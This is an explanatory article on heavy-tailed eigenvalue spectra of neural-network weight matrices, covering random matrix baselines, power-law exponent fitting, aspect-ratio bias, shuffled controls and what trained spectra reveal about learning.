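# Heavy-tailed weight spectra as a sign of what a neural network has learned

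## Background: weight matrices, their spectra and the random baseline

The learned part of a neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. They start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network does its task well. Random matrix theory precisely predicts the spectrum, or set of eigenvalues, of the random matrices. After training, the spectrum departs from this prediction, often with a long tail of large values. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that training itself produces these tails and that they are associated with better performance on new data. If that is right, an auditor could look for learned structure in a model without having its training data or working out what any part of the model does. How far the auditor can trust this check depends on what a spectrum measures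 and what the random prediction rules out.

### Singular values and the weight spectrum

A network layer with M inputs and N outputs, where N is at least as large as M, has a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns. The layer multiplies its inputs by W, adds a constant to each of the N results and passes them through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) uses as its main example a small image classifier whose hidden layers have 512 units each, so the matrix between two of them has 262,144 entries.

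Multiplication by W stretches some inputs more than others. The inputs of length 1 form a sphere, and W maps this sphere to an ellipsoid whose half-axis lengths are the singular values of W. If a matrix with two columns has singular values 3 and 0.5, it triples the length of inputs in one direction, halves the length of inputs in the perpendicular direction, and scales all other inputs by a factor between 0.5 and 3. In the singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, the columns of V are the perpendicular input directions, the diagonal entries of Σ are the singular values, and the columns of U are the corresponding output directions. A large singular value means that the layer strongly amplifies a particular pattern of inputs.

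The squared length of the output Wx is xᵀWᵀWx, so the squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of the M × M matrix WᵀW. This set of eigenvalues is the weight spectrum, and many papers call its histogram the empirical spectral density, or ESD. The spectrum contains the amounts by which W stretches its inputs but not the directions, so two layers that amplify different features of their inputs by the same amounts have the same spectrum.

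Martin and Mahoney study X = WᵀW/N, where N is the number of rows in W. Dividing by N makes matrices of different heights comparable. The average eigenvalue of X equals the mean squared entry of W, which is the variance σ² if the entries average zero.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Suppose now that the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². One might expect such a matrix to favour no direction, with every eigenvalue of X at σ². That is nearly true only when N is vastly larger than M. Otherwise the columns of W overlap slightly by chance, and the many small overlaps add up to a wide spread of eigenvalues. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967, describes the spread. As N and M grow while the ratio Q = N/M stays fixed, the histogram of eigenvalues approaches

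ρ(λ) = Q/(2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

between the edges λ₋ and λ₊, and zero outside them, where

λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)².

John Wishart introduced this kind of random matrix into statistics in 1928. *Quantum chaotic systems* (2026) notes that almost forty years passed before anyone calculated its eigenvalue density.

With Q = 4 and σ = 1, the edges are (1 − ½)² = 0.25 and (1 + ½)² = 2.25. A noise matrix with 1,600 rows and 400 columns has 400 eigenvalues that average 1, and nearly all of them lie between these edges.

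The reason for such hard edges shows up in the derivation that Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, gives by the cavity method, a device from the physics of disordered materials. Let G(z) be the average of 1/(z − λ) over all eigenvalues λ. Take one column out of W and write its contribution to G in terms of the matrix that remains. The contribution contains a sum of very many independent terms, and such a sum lies very close to its average. Removing one column among many also hardly changes G. The result is an equation that G must satisfy by itself, with no reference to the individual entries. For Q = 4 and σ = 1 it comes to

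(z/4)·G² − (z − ¾)·G + 1 = 0.

The discriminant of this quadratic is (z − 0.25)(z − 2.25). It is negative between 0.25 and 2.25, so G has an imaginary part there, and dividing that part by π gives the density of eigenvalues. Outside the interval, G is real and the density is zero.

If the entries are independent and have finite variance, only their variance matters in the limit, not the shape of their distribution. Thamm and colleagues initialize their network with the standard method of drawing weights from a uniform distribution, and they note that Gaussian weights would give the same distribution of singular values. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of deep learning built around weight spectra, can therefore use the law to describe a typical layer before training.

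In a finite matrix, the edges of the spectrum are not perfectly sharp. Martin and Mahoney give the typical fluctuation of the largest eigenvalue as λ₊^(2/3) · M^(−2/3) / √Q, which is about 0.016 for the 1,600 by 400 matrix. An eigenvalue of 2.27 is therefore within the normal range. An eigenvalue of 7 lies some 300 such fluctuations beyond the edge, and independent entries of variance 1 do not produce it by chance. The explanation may simply be a larger variance. If the entries had a variance of 3.2, the upper edge would be at 7.2 and an eigenvalue of 7 would be ordinary.

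### Bulk, outliers and heavy tails

The part of a spectrum that fits the random baseline is the bulk, and single eigenvalues beyond its upper edge are outliers, or spikes. The simplest way to make an outlier is to let many rows of the matrix share a pattern. Baron works out the case in which each row of noise receives a random multiple of one fixed direction v of length 1, and the multiples have variance β. If β is greater than σ²/√Q, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and settles at

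(σ² + β)(1 + σ²/(Qβ)).

In the example the threshold is β = 0.5, and an outlier at 7 corresponds to a β of about 5.7. If v spreads evenly over the 400 columns, this adds only about 0.014 to the variance of each weight, which was 1 to begin with, so nobody would find the pattern by looking at weights one at a time. But the top eigenvector points almost exactly along v, with a squared overlap of about 0.95 between the two directions.

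Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays at 2.25, and in the limit of large matrices its eigenvector has no overlap with v. Mathematicians call the change at the threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. A matrix can therefore contain a weak pattern that can't be detected from its largest eigenvalue.

The eigenvalues of many trained matrices thin out gradually over a long range instead of dividing neatly into a bulk and a few outliers. Researchers often describe this with a power law, a density ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), in which each doubling of λ reduces the density by the same factor, 2^α. With α = 3, the density falls eightfold from λ = 1 to 2 and again from 10 to 20. An exponential density e^(−λ) falls by a factor of less than 3 from 1 to 2 and by a factor of about 22,000 from 10 to 20. A smaller α means a heavier tail, but α is hard to estimate from a few hundred eigenvalues.

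In probability theory, a random quantity Y has a heavy right tail if no decaying exponential bounds the tail or, equivalently, if the average of e^(tY) is infinite for every positive t. Power laws meet this condition, but so do some other distributions, such as the log-normal, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed. A single weight matrix has finitely many eigenvalues, so its spectrum has a largest value and cannot be heavy-tailed in this sense. The literature on neural networks uses the term more loosely, for spectra whose large eigenvalues roughly follow a power law over a limited range. Martin and Mahoney, for example, describe spectra that are "Heavy-Tailed, but with finite support".

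This looseness matters because over a short range a power law, a log-normal and several other curves look much alike. Heavy tails in the spectrum are also distinct from heavy tails in the entries, though the second can cause the first. If the entries of W are independent but follow a power law, with a density that falls as 1/x^(1+μ) and μ below 2, their variance is infinite and the Marchenko–Pastur law does not apply. The spectrum then has a power-law tail with α = 1 + μ/2, as Martin and Mahoney set out. A heavy-tailed spectrum is therefore evidence against noise of moderate size, but anyone reading it as evidence of correlation between the weights should first check that a few huge entries are not responsible.

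### The random matrix as a null hypothesis

A null hypothesis assumes that nothing of interest is happening, and is precise enough for data to contradict it. Physicists used random matrices in roughly this way long before anyone applied them to neural networks.

In the 1950s Eugene Wigner wanted to understand the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. Experiments that scattered slow neutrons from thorium showed narrow resonances about 20 electronvolts apart, too many for any model of the nucleus to predict one by one. The levels are eigenvalues of an unknown matrix, the Hamiltonian. Wigner replaced it with a random symmetric matrix and, instead of predicting individual levels, studied what Freeman Dyson called "the general appearance and the degree of irregularity of the level structure" (quoted in *Lectures on random matrix theory and symmetric spaces*). The theory predicts how often two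 neighbouring levels lie a given distance apart, and in particular that they seldom lie very close together. A collection of 1,726 measured spacings agrees well with this prediction, but the overall histogram of levels does not match the theory. Baron explains that the predicted histogram, a semicircle, changes with the details of the random model, while the spacings are nearly the same for a very wide class of matrices.

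Weidenmüller and Mitchell (2008) explain in *Random Matrices and Chaos in Nuclear Physics* that if the fluctuations of a spectrum agree with the random prediction and nothing else is known about the system, the system is generic, and the spectrum yields no information beyond the average spacing. If the fluctuations disagree with the prediction, one may be able to deduce something more about the system from the spectrum. This rule concerns what an observer can learn, not whether the system itself is random. The levels of a nucleus look random even though the nucleus obeys definite laws and its particles interact strongly.

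The stock market is a closer precedent because its random baseline is the Marchenko–Pastur law itself. In *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues computed the correlation matrix of daily price changes for 406 American stocks over 1,309 days between 1991 and 1996, and compared its eigenvalues with those the law predicts for unrelated stocks. About 94% of the eigenvalues fitted the law, but the largest was about 25 times the predicted upper edge. Its eigenvector had roughly equal components on all the stocks, so it represented the market as a whole moving up and down.

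That 94% depends on the variance assigned to the supposed noise. Since the large eigenvalues take up part of the total variance, Laloux and colleagues lowered the noise variance from 1 to 0.85 to allow for the market, and then to 0.74 because that fitted best. By the formula for the edges, this moves the upper edge from about 2.4 to 1.8, so an eigenvalue of 2 counts as noise under the first setting and as possible information under the last. Anyone who fits a bulk to a trained weight matrix also has to choose a noise variance.

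The bulk may also contain real correlations. In *The bulk of the stock market correlation matrix is not pure noise*, Kwapień, Drożdż and Oświęcimka repeated the comparison for 100 large American companies and found that more eigenvalues fell outside the random range as the price records grew longer. They suggest that measurement noise had masked real correlations in the short records. This is expected, because the BBP threshold falls as the number of observations rises. A market analyst can wait for more data, but a weight matrix has a fixed number of rows, so a pattern below the threshold stays below it.

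Thamm and colleagues apply the method to neural networks, following the earlier nuclear and financial work, and call the random matrix a "zero information hypothesis". They also describe a case where the method fails, in which a student network is trained to imitate a teacher network of the same design with random weights. A perfect student has learned all it could, yet its weights show no deviation from the random baseline. Agreement with the baseline therefore does not prove that a network has learned nothing.

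### Organized and disorganized complexity

In *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1948) uses billiards to show how the difficulty of a problem changes with the number of objects. Classical mechanics can describe the motion of one ball easily and of two or three with effort, but ten or fifteen require an impractical amount of work. With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem becomes easier again because one can ask about averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail per second or how far a ball rolls before it hits another. Weaver calls such problems disorganized complexity. A life insurance company relies on the same principle when it predicts the number of deaths in a year without knowing who will die.

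The method works only if the balls move in a disordered way. If someone lines them up and sends them along parallel paths, they never collide or touch two of the four rails, and the averages are wrong. Weaver places problems of organized complexity between the few balls and the disordered millions. In these problems, many factors depend on one another and form a whole. His examples include what a gene is, why an evening primrose opens when it does and what sets the price of wheat. He writes that for these problems "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages".

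Random matrix theory suits disorganized complexity, such as a system of millions of balls. Weidenmüller and Mitchell compare it to thermodynamics, and Baron to statistical mechanics, because it ignores a matrix's individual entries and uses their summary statistics. A trained network looks much more like a case of organized complexity, since what it does depends on how its weights fit together. This raises the question of whether a statistic based on a theory of noise can detect organization.

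A weight matrix's spectrum can show that its entries are arranged in a pattern. In the 1,600 by 400 example, the shared pattern produces an outlier at 7. Shuffling the entries at random removes the outlier without changing any of their values, so it must come from their arrangement. But the outlier doesn't show that the matrix is organized, if organization means structure that training put into the weights and that the network's performance depends on. The direction v in the example was arbitrary, and the outlier would be at 7 whether the network needed v or would do better without it.

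## How the tail of a spectrum is measured

To compare layers and models, researchers reduce each spectrum to a few numbers. The main one is the tail exponent α, which describes how quickly eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger. WeightWatcher, an open-source program by Charles Martin, calculates α from the weights alone. The calculation involves several choices, some of which change α considerably.

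### From a layer to a list of eigenvalues

The weights in many layers already form a matrix. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) analyses GPT, an early OpenAI language model, in which some of the matrices have 2,304 rows and 768 columns and so give 768 eigenvalues each. Some layers are too small to be useful. Martin and Mahoney leave out the last layer of LeNet5, a digit recognizer from the 1990s, because it has only 10 eigenvalues.

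Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, need an extra step before their singular values can be computed. Their weights form a table with four indices: filter height, filter width, input channel and output channel. Martin and colleagues list three ways to get singular values from this table: taking a separate matrix for each position in the filter, stacking these matrices into one tall matrix, or applying a Fourier transform to the filters first. They consider the Fourier method mathematically sound but slow, and stacking ambiguous. They use separate matrices, which is the fastest method and the easiest to reproduce.

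The spectrum of a convolutional layer depends on whether its weights are split into one matrix per filter position or stacked into a single matrix. With 3 by 3 filters, 256 input channels and 512 output channels, splitting gives nine matrices of 512 by 256, and stacking gives one of 4,608 by 256. For noise of variance 1, the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law is about 2.9 for each of the nine matrices and about 1.5 for the stacked one, so the two methods give different spectra even for an untrained layer.

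Squaring the singular values gives the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Some papers then divide these by the number of rows, which does not change α because α depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues.

### Fitting the exponent

On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line. Martin and Mahoney advise looking for a straight stretch before fitting anything, since the fitting program returns an exponent for any data. The fit follows a method that Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published in 2009. Suppose that the tail begins at a cut-off λ_min. A power law from there upwards has the density

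p(λ) = ((α − 1)/λ_min) · (λ/λ_min)^(−α),

where the factor in front makes the total probability 1. The maximum-likelihood method picks the α that makes the n observed tail eigenvalues most probable. The logarithm of their joint probability is n ln(α − 1) − α Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min), plus terms without α. It peaks where n/(α − 1) equals the sum, which gives

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min).

If λ_min is 2 and the tail eigenvalues are 2.2, 2.6, 3.2, 4.5 and 9.0, the logarithms of their ratios to λ_min are 0.095, 0.262, 0.470, 0.811 and 1.504, which add up to 3.14. So α is 1 + 5/3.14, or about 2.6.

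Under an exact power law, ln(λ/λ_min) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/(α − 1). The average of n independent values typically differs from the true mean by a fraction 1/√n of that mean, so the standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√n. For the five eigenvalues this is 0.7, so the true exponent could easily be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.3. With 100 tail eigenvalues and the same α, the error would be about 0.16. These figures are rough, because the eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent (neighbouring ones tend not to lie close together) and the formula does not include uncertainty about where the tail begins.

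WeightWatcher chooses where the tail begins by trying different cut-offs. For each one, it fits α and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed share of tail eigenvalues below a given λ and the share the fitted curve predicts. It keeps the cut-off with the smallest distance. In the example, the largest gap is just below λ = 2.6, where 20% of the tail eigenvalues are smaller but the curve predicts 34%, so the distance is 0.14.

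A small distance does not prove that the tail is a power law. An exponential curve fitted to the same five eigenvalues has a distance of 0.19, and five points are far too few to decide between the two. Even with many more eigenvalues, the tails of many trained layers fail formal tests for a power law.

Some researchers use the Hill estimator instead of searching for a cut-off. They choose the number k of tail eigenvalues, set λ_min to the next largest eigenvalue and apply the same formula. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, prefer this method because earlier work found it more reliable for adjusting the training of individual layers.

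Hadfield (2026) points out in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* that α here is the usual Pareto exponent plus 1, because α describes the density of eigenvalues and the Pareto exponent describes the share above a given value. Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *HTMuon* that if the k-th largest singular value is proportional to k^(−s), then α = 1 + 1/(2s). The tenth-largest eigenvalue is then a tenth of the largest when α = 2, about a third when α = 3, and nearly two thirds when α = 6.

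### Statistics of shape and of size

Researchers use several other statistics alongside α. This table gives their values for a matrix whose only eigenvalues are the five in the example, and for the same matrix with every weight multiplied by 10, which multiplies every eigenvalue by 100. Logarithms are base 10.

| Statistic | Definition | Value | Weights × 10 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
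| Tail exponent | α from the fit | 2.59 | 2.59 | shape |
| Stable rank | Σλ_i / λ_max | 2.39 | 2.39 | shape |
| Frobenius norm, squared | Σλ_i | 21.5 | 2,150 | size |
| Spectral norm, squared | λ_max | 9.0 | 900 | size |
| Weighted alpha | α log λ_max | 2.47 | 7.65 | both |
| Log α-norm | log Σλ_i^α | 2.59 | 7.77 | both |

The squared Frobenius norm is also the sum of the squares of all the weights, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. Papers usually take the logarithm of each norm and average it over the layers, but their conventions differ. For example, *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) defines the log spectral norm as the logarithm of the largest singular value, which is half the logarithm of λ_max.

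Stable rank is a rough count of the directions in which a matrix acts strongly. It runs from 1, when one eigenvalue dominates, to the full number of eigenvalues, when all are equal. A single outlier can lower it a lot. The 1,600 by 400 noise matrix from the previous section has a stable rank of about 178. Adding the shared pattern, which puts an outlier at 7, lowers it to about 58, although the spectrum still has no power-law tail. Martin and Mahoney also use the matrix entropy, which treats each eigenvalue's share of the total as a probability and is near its maximum of 1 for a random matrix. They find that the entropy changes very little in training, and they prefer stable rank.

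Martin and colleagues introduce the α-norm, which is closely related to weighted alpha. The two are close in the table because the largest eigenvalue contributes about three quarters of the sum in the α-norm. Both statistics are averages over a model's layers, and both mix the shape of the tail with the size of the weights, which can make them misleading. When λ_max is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so a lighter tail lowers weighted alpha instead of raising it. A layer with unusually large or small weights can also distort the average. In GPT, the largest eigenvalue is between about 10 and 100 in most layers but around 100,000 in the first embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers. Martin and colleagues therefore leave the embedding layers out of their averages, and they recommend looking at α and λ_max separately when a model may be faulty.

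### How researchers read α

Martin and Mahoney propose that training builds correlations into the weights that restrain overfitting, much as a deliberate penalty on large weights would. In their account, called heavy-tailed self-regularization (HT-SR), stronger correlations produce a smaller α. Martin and colleagues expect well-trained layers to have an α between 2 and 4, with the best models near 2, and treat values far above 6 as a likely sign that a power law fits badly.

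Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, call α = 2 ideal and interpret lower values as overfitting. They take this boundary between good generalization and overfitting from SETOL. They describe a layer with α above 5 or 6 as close to random, but note that this limit is loose because it can depend on the ratio of rows to columns.

Other researchers set different upper limits. Preen and Smith consider an α of 2 to 4 healthy and anything above 4 under-trained or nearly random, while Hadfield puts the heavy-tailed range at 2 to 6. A layer with α = 5 is therefore within Hadfield's range, at the upper limit of Prakash and Martin's, and above Preen and Smith's.

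An average over layers can also hide a problem. Prakash and Martin examined a small image classifier before it had learned to generalize and found that α averaged 4.0, but was 5.0 in one layer and 2.9 in the other.

### Finite size and the choice of cut-off

Martin and Mahoney tested the fitting method on random matrices whose tail exponent α is known from theory. They filled 2,000 by 1,000 matrices with independent entries drawn from power laws with different exponents μ, then compared the fitted α with the theoretical value, 1 + μ/2. The two agreed well for μ below 2. For μ between 2 and 4, the fits deviated substantially because the matrices were finite, and above 4 they were unreliable. The errors also changed with the shape of the matrix.

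They conclude from such tests that the estimator works reasonably well only for α between about 1.5 and 3.5. Martin and colleagues give a similar range, 2 to 4, and call the method imprecise for larger exponents. They still think it can distinguish a large α from a small one, even when the exact value of the large α means little.

Large exponents are hard to estimate because the tail covers a short range. With α = 2, a hundred eigenvalues that follow the power law exactly span a factor of 100. With α = 6, they span a factor of only 2.5, and many curves fit about equally well. This weakens the upper limit of the good range, because the estimate is becoming unreliable there whether the limit is set at 4, 5 or 6.

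The estimate of α also depends on the cut-off. In the worked example, raising λ_min from 2 to 3 leaves three tail eigenvalues and moves α from 2.6 to 2.9. Raising it to 4 leaves two and gives 3.2. Prakash and Martin warn that a cut-off that is too high makes the tail too short and α too large. They also found it very hard to fit the tail reliably in a small language-model-style network that learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder), because the whole spectrum looked like one very heavy-tailed power law with an exponent far below 2.

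### The effect of a matrix's shape

The Marchenko–Pastur law depends on the ratio of rows to columns, so two untrained layers of different shapes can have different exponents. When the Hill estimator is applied to the larger half of the eigenvalues of pure noise, the Marchenko–Pastur formula gives an α of about 2.1 for a large square matrix, 3.5 for one with four times as many rows as columns, and 3.8 for the proportions of a 512 by 100 matrix. The square matrix has learned nothing, but its α is almost exactly the value considered ideal in HT-SR. The usual bands for α therefore cannot be applied to a Hill estimate with a fixed k.

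Hu and colleagues call this effect aspect-ratio bias and demonstrate it on two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and VGG-19, with their initial random weights. All the layers were equally untrained, but the standard method gave some a much higher α than others, and the final layer's α rose as the researchers widened the network. The bias remains after training. In ResNet-34 and VGG-16 networks trained to sort small photographs into 100 categories, the final layer has a 512-by-100 weight matrix. The standard method gave these final layers a larger α than is typical of well-trained layers, which would suggest that they were poorly trained.

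Their correction, fixed-aspect-ratio matrix subsampling (FARMS), slides a window of fixed shape across the weight matrix, computes the eigenvalues of each submatrix, pools them and fits α to the pool. For convolutional layers, it instead pools eigenvalues over the positions in the filter, fits α for each window and averages the results. With this correction, the layers of the untrained networks had nearly the same α.

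The correction has its own settings, including the shape of the windows. Hu and colleagues compared shapes by using α to set a separate learning rate for each layer. Square windows gave the highest test accuracy, but the margin was small. With ResNet-18, they reached 79.53% (standard deviation 0.18 points), and the other shapes reached 79.13% to 79.33%.

Window size mattered more when α was used to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. After 80% of the weights were deleted, the model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 96 without the correction, 79 to 87 with windows of 2,000 by 2,000, and 88 to 99 with windows of 500 by 500. These experiments test whether the corrected α is useful for tuning a network, not whether it is close to a true exponent.

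Smaller windows also make weak patterns harder to detect. Under the BBP threshold, a pattern shared by the rows of a 512 by 100 matrix with noise variance σ² produces an outlier once its strength β exceeds about 0.44σ². In a 100 by 100 piece of the same matrix, β must exceed σ². A pattern of strength 0.7σ² produces an outlier in the whole matrix but not in the pieces.

### The shuffled control

Randomly permuting the entries of W provides a simple control. The shuffled matrix has the same shape and the same weights, including any very large ones, but in a random arrangement. If the original spectrum has a heavy tail and the shuffled one fits the Marchenko–Pastur law, the tail came from the arrangement of the weights. If large eigenvalues remain after shuffling, a few very large weights are probably responsible.

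In the 1,600 by 400 matrix, shuffling removed the outlier that came from a shared pattern. A single weight of about 95, among weights of typical size 1, also produces an outlier near 7. Shuffling only moves this weight to another place in the matrix, so the outlier stays near 7.

WeightWatcher runs this check automatically. It shuffles the matrix, estimates the noise variance from the bulk of the new spectrum, and reports any eigenvalue that lies beyond the upper edge by more than the expected fluctuation. Prakash and Martin call such eigenvalues correlation traps. The name is confusing because shuffling has already removed the correlations, and the traps indicate unusual individual weights. Traps can also distort the fit of α, so the check is worth doing before interpreting α.

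The same control helps with aspect-ratio bias. The shuffled matrix has the same shape and individual weights as the original, so its α is the value those produce by themselves. If a 512 by 100 layer and its shuffled copy both have a Hill estimate of 3.8, the estimate is no evidence of learning.

However, the original and shuffled spectra can differ because of unequal weight scales as well as correlations between weights. Suppose that all the weights in W are independent, but those in half the columns are twice as large as those in the other half. The spectrum then departs from the Marchenko–Pastur law, and shuffling removes the departure by mixing weights across columns. The control would show that the arrangement of the weights matters, but not that the weights are correlated.

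## How trained spectra differ from random ones

Training changes some weight matrices much more than others. In an old digit recognizer, a handful of eigenvalues lie outside the bulk, which still fits the Marchenko–Pastur law. In larger image classifiers, the law fits badly for any choice of noise variance. Researchers agree that these departures exist, but disagree about how much of a trained matrix remains random and whether the tail is a power law.

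### LeNet5, AlexNet and Inception

Martin and Mahoney, whose paper first circulated in 2018, retrained LeNet5 on images of handwritten digits until it classified 99.25% of the test images correctly. They then examined the 2,450 × 500 weight matrix of its first dense layer, in which every input affects every output. Most of the matrix's 500 eigenvalues fit the Marchenko–Pastur law with an upper edge near 3.5. A few more lie between 3.5 and 5, and separate outliers extend to about 25. The edge of a noise matrix this size typically fluctuates by only about 0.02, so even an eigenvalue of 4 is far outside the random range.

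AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, has three dense layers. Martin and Mahoney fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law to each by adjusting the noise variance and judging the fit by eye. In the first layer (9,216 by 4,096), the curve covers a good part of the eigenvalues, but the bulk slopes gradually into a tail with no visible edge. In the second (4,096 by 4,096), they found no good fit even when they also varied the ratio of rows to columns, and they could not determine an edge. The third (4,096 by 1,000) also departs strongly from the law. The fitted values of α are 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02.

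The largest eigenvalue in AlexNet's first dense layer is about 30, not much more than LeNet5's 25. The spectra differ mainly between the bulk and the largest eigenvalue, where LeNet5 has a few separate spikes and AlexNet has a continuous slope. Martin and Mahoney conclude that a single threshold separates signal from noise in LeNet5, while AlexNet has correlations at every scale and no such threshold. Size may explain part of the difference, since the AlexNet layer has eight times as many eigenvalues spread over a similar range.

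InceptionV3, a later and more accurate classifier, fits this pattern less well. One of its two dense layers has a spectrum with two humps, and the other has a weaker version of the same shape. The fitted α is 5.26 for the first and 4.48 for the second, both above the range in which the fitting method is reliable. Martin and Mahoney suggest that the network may not be fully optimized and that further refinement could give it a true heavy tail, but they do not test this.

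Most other networks they examined looked more like AlexNet. They fitted α to 24 layers from image classifiers and 82 from language-processing models, all available by 2018. More than 80% of the layers had an α between 2 and 4, and nearly all the rest were below 6.

### The 5+1 phases

Martin and Mahoney treat a trained matrix as the sum of a noise matrix and a signal that training added. As the signal grows relative to the noise, the histogram of eigenvalues passes through five phases. They call the scheme "5+1" because they add a sixth phase, rank collapse, which is a failure that can occur when training restrains the weights too strongly.

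| Phase | Histogram | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | A Marchenko–Pastur curve with a sharp upper edge and nothing beyond it | Absent, or too weak to see |
| Bleeding-out | The same curve with a small shelf of eigenvalues just past the edge | Just strong enough to separate from the noise |
| Bulk plus spikes | The same curve, then a gap, then one or more eigenvalues far to the right | Strong, but in only a few directions |
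| Bulk-decay | A bulk that the curve fits poorly and that slopes into a tail, with some eigenvalues very far out | Complex, and no longer confined to the spikes |
| Heavy-tailed | No usable Marchenko–Pastur fit, and a long tail that is roughly straight on logarithmic axes | Much stronger than the noise |
| Rank collapse | A tall spike at zero | One or a few directions dominate, and the matrix loses many of the others |

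LeNet5's layer has spikes and some bleeding-out. AlexNet's first dense layer is between bulk-decay and heavy-tailed, and its other two are heavy-tailed. The phases can describe one network at different stages of training or different kinds of trained networks. In a small version of AlexNet, Martin and Mahoney produced all five main phases by changing only the batch size, the number of examples the network processes between weight updates.

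The "MP soft rank", the upper edge of the bulk divided by the largest eigenvalue, is used to follow a layer through the phases. It is 1 for noise and about 0.14 for the LeNet5 layer. When no bulk fits, the analyst sets the edge to zero, so a soft rank of zero reflects the analyst's judgement that there is no bulk.

The boundaries between the earlier phases also depend on judgement. Martin and Mahoney fitted the same layer of the small AlexNet in two ways. When they placed the edge where the bulk appeared to end, they counted nine spikes, but the fitted curve predicted more eigenvalues just below the edge than there were. When they moved the edge inwards to match the bulk better, eighteen eigenvalues lay outside it. They prefer the second fit but say it is hard to identify from a single training run.

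The phases can also overlap. In six of the 24 image-classifier layers, the smallest singular value was close to zero, a mild form of rank collapse, but the upper part of the spectrum was still heavy-tailed.

### Spacings between singular values

A histogram shows the coarse shape of a spectrum. Thamm and colleagues also tested the fine structure, using the same prediction about neighbouring levels that physicists had used for atomic nuclei. Their main network sorts small photographs into ten categories. It memorizes all its training images and classifies 54.7% of new ones correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

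The test starts by rescaling the singular values so that the average distance between neighbours is 1 everywhere in the spectrum. This removes the overall shape of the histogram and leaves only the local pattern. For a random matrix, the distance s between neighbours has, to a very good approximation, the density

p(s) = (πs/2) · exp(−πs²/4),

which is called the Wigner surmise. Fewer than 1% of distances should be below 0.1. If the singular values were independent of one another, nearly 10% would be.

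The distances in the trained network matched this prediction, as did those in every other layer that Thamm and colleagues tested. They tested 22 layers in all, including the dense layers of AlexNet and of two larger image classifiers, VGG16 and VGG19. They measured the agreement with a p-value, the probability that data from the predicted distribution would deviate from it at least as much as the real data did. A p-value below 0.05 would have counted against the prediction, and the lowest of the 22 was 0.16.

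They also counted how many singular values fall in a window of a given length on the rescaled axis. If the values were independent, the count in a window expected to hold ten would typically be off by about three. In a random matrix it is off by about one, because the values repel each other and so spread out evenly. The trained networks again behaved much like random matrices and differed only slightly from their state before training.

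Thamm and colleagues infer that most of the weights remain random. But AlexNet's second dense layer passes the spacing test with a p-value of 0.23, even though Martin and Mahoney could find no Marchenko–Pastur fit for it. Both results can hold because very different matrices can have the same local spacings. A noise matrix with columns of unequal scale departs from the Marchenko–Pastur law, but its spacings still follow the surmise. The same is true of many matrices with correlated columns. The spacing test can therefore show that a spectrum has no unusual local pattern, but it provides little evidence about whether the matrix contains learned structure.

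### The directions behind the singular values

The singular vectors provide more direct evidence. In a noise matrix with m inputs, each input singular vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so its entries follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, about 0.044 for 512 inputs. Physicists call this the Porter–Thomas distribution. Thamm and colleagues tested the entries of every vector against it and averaged the p-values over groups of neighbouring vectors. For noise, these averages should be near 0.5.

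In Thamm and colleagues' main network and in the first dense layers of AlexNet and VGG19, only the vectors of the largest singular values failed the test for randomness. These vectors were also more concentrated on a few inputs than random vectors would be. A convolutional layer in a smaller network had failures at both ends of the spectrum, but Thamm and colleagues consider this result less reliable because the layer has only 300 singular values.

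In these results, the vectors that differ most clearly from random ones are in the same part of the spectrum as the outliers. The remaining vectors aren't necessarily noise, because the test uses the sizes of a vector's entries but not which inputs they belong to. A learned direction whose entries happened to follow a bell curve would therefore pass as random. A vector can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to learning. For example, a single huge weight produces a vector with almost all its length in one entry.

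### Lazy and rich training

A network can learn a task with its weights barely moving from their random starting values, which is called the lazy regime, or moving a long way, which is called the rich regime. Thamm and colleagues controlled the regime by multiplying the network's outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights are enough to alter the predictions, so training stays lazy. To check the regime, they replaced each network with a linear approximation around its starting weights, which hardly affected the accuracy of lazy networks but greatly reduced that of rich ones.

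The second hidden layer of the lazy network, which had a constant of 5, kept an almost unchanged Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, and all its singular vectors looked random. The rich network, which had a constant of 0.5, had more large singular values than an ordinary network, and the vectors of both its smallest and largest singular values failed the Porter–Thomas test. The spacings between singular values matched the random prediction in both networks.

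The ordinary network, with a constant of 1, had the best test accuracy, at 55.2%. The rich network reached 52.7% and the lazy one 50.4%. So the network whose spectrum departed most from the random baseline was not the most accurate, and a network with almost no visible departure was less than five percentage points behind the best.

The lazy layer had still learned something useful. When Thamm and colleagues reset it to its starting weights, the network's accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%. The changes from training were too small to show up against the layer's random starting weights.

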